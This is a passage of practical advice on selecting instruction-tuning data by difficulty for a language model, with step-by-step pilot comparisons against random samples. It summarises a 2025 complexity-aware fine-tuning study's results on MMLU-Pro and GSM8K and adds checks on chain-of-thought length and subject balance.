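1. Set aside test questions with checkable answers from the intended task, add a general test such as MMLU, and score the model before any training.
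2. Have the model answer each training instruction several times, and sort the instructions into those it usually, sometimes and never gets right. A model with pretraining only needs a little instruction tuning first. For open-ended instructions, use the conditioned loss instead, and compare only examples of the same type and similar length.
3. Where an instruction has several responses, discard the wrong ones and keep the one with the lowest loss per token.
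4. Train on a sample from each group and on a random sample of the whole dataset, with the same number of tokens and updates for each. Repeat with another random seed.
5. Run the comparison again with several times as much data, because the best group may change.

With a few thousand examples, the instructions the model usually or sometimes gets right are a sensible starting point. With tens of thousands, harder ones should make up a larger share. InstructDiff's filter, which drops both extremes, is a reasonable default when there is no time for a pilot.

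One can also keep the hard questions and give them more explanation. In *Complexity-aware fine-tuning*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2025) sorted multiple-choice questions by how uncertain the model was about its answer. They trained it on bare answers for the easier two thirds and on a large model's chains of thought for the hardest third. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-3B reached 52% with this method, compared with 39% when trained only on bare answers and 50% when trained only on chains of thought, which took about five times as many tokens. In shorter runs, the method scored 50%, compared with 47% when only the easier questions came with reasoning. None of the main comparisons gives reasoning to a random third of the questions, so much of the gain may come from seeing some reasoning at all. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B scored 13% with bare answers and 82% with the mixed method.

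For a model this small, it helps to check separately whether long chains of thought are a problem by counting how many test answers reach the length limit. If many do, shorter solutions or more epochs are worth trying before concluding that the problems are too hard. Another option is to mix short and long chains, as in Mix Distillation, provided that every run gets the same number of updates.

Before adopting a selection, it helps to compare its mix of subjects and average response length with those of the random sample. If math has nearly disappeared, as it may have for Mistral-7B, it is better to choose the examples within each subject separately. If the selected responses are much longer, the difficulty rule is worth keeping only if it still does better on the checkable tests than training on a random sample of equally long responses.
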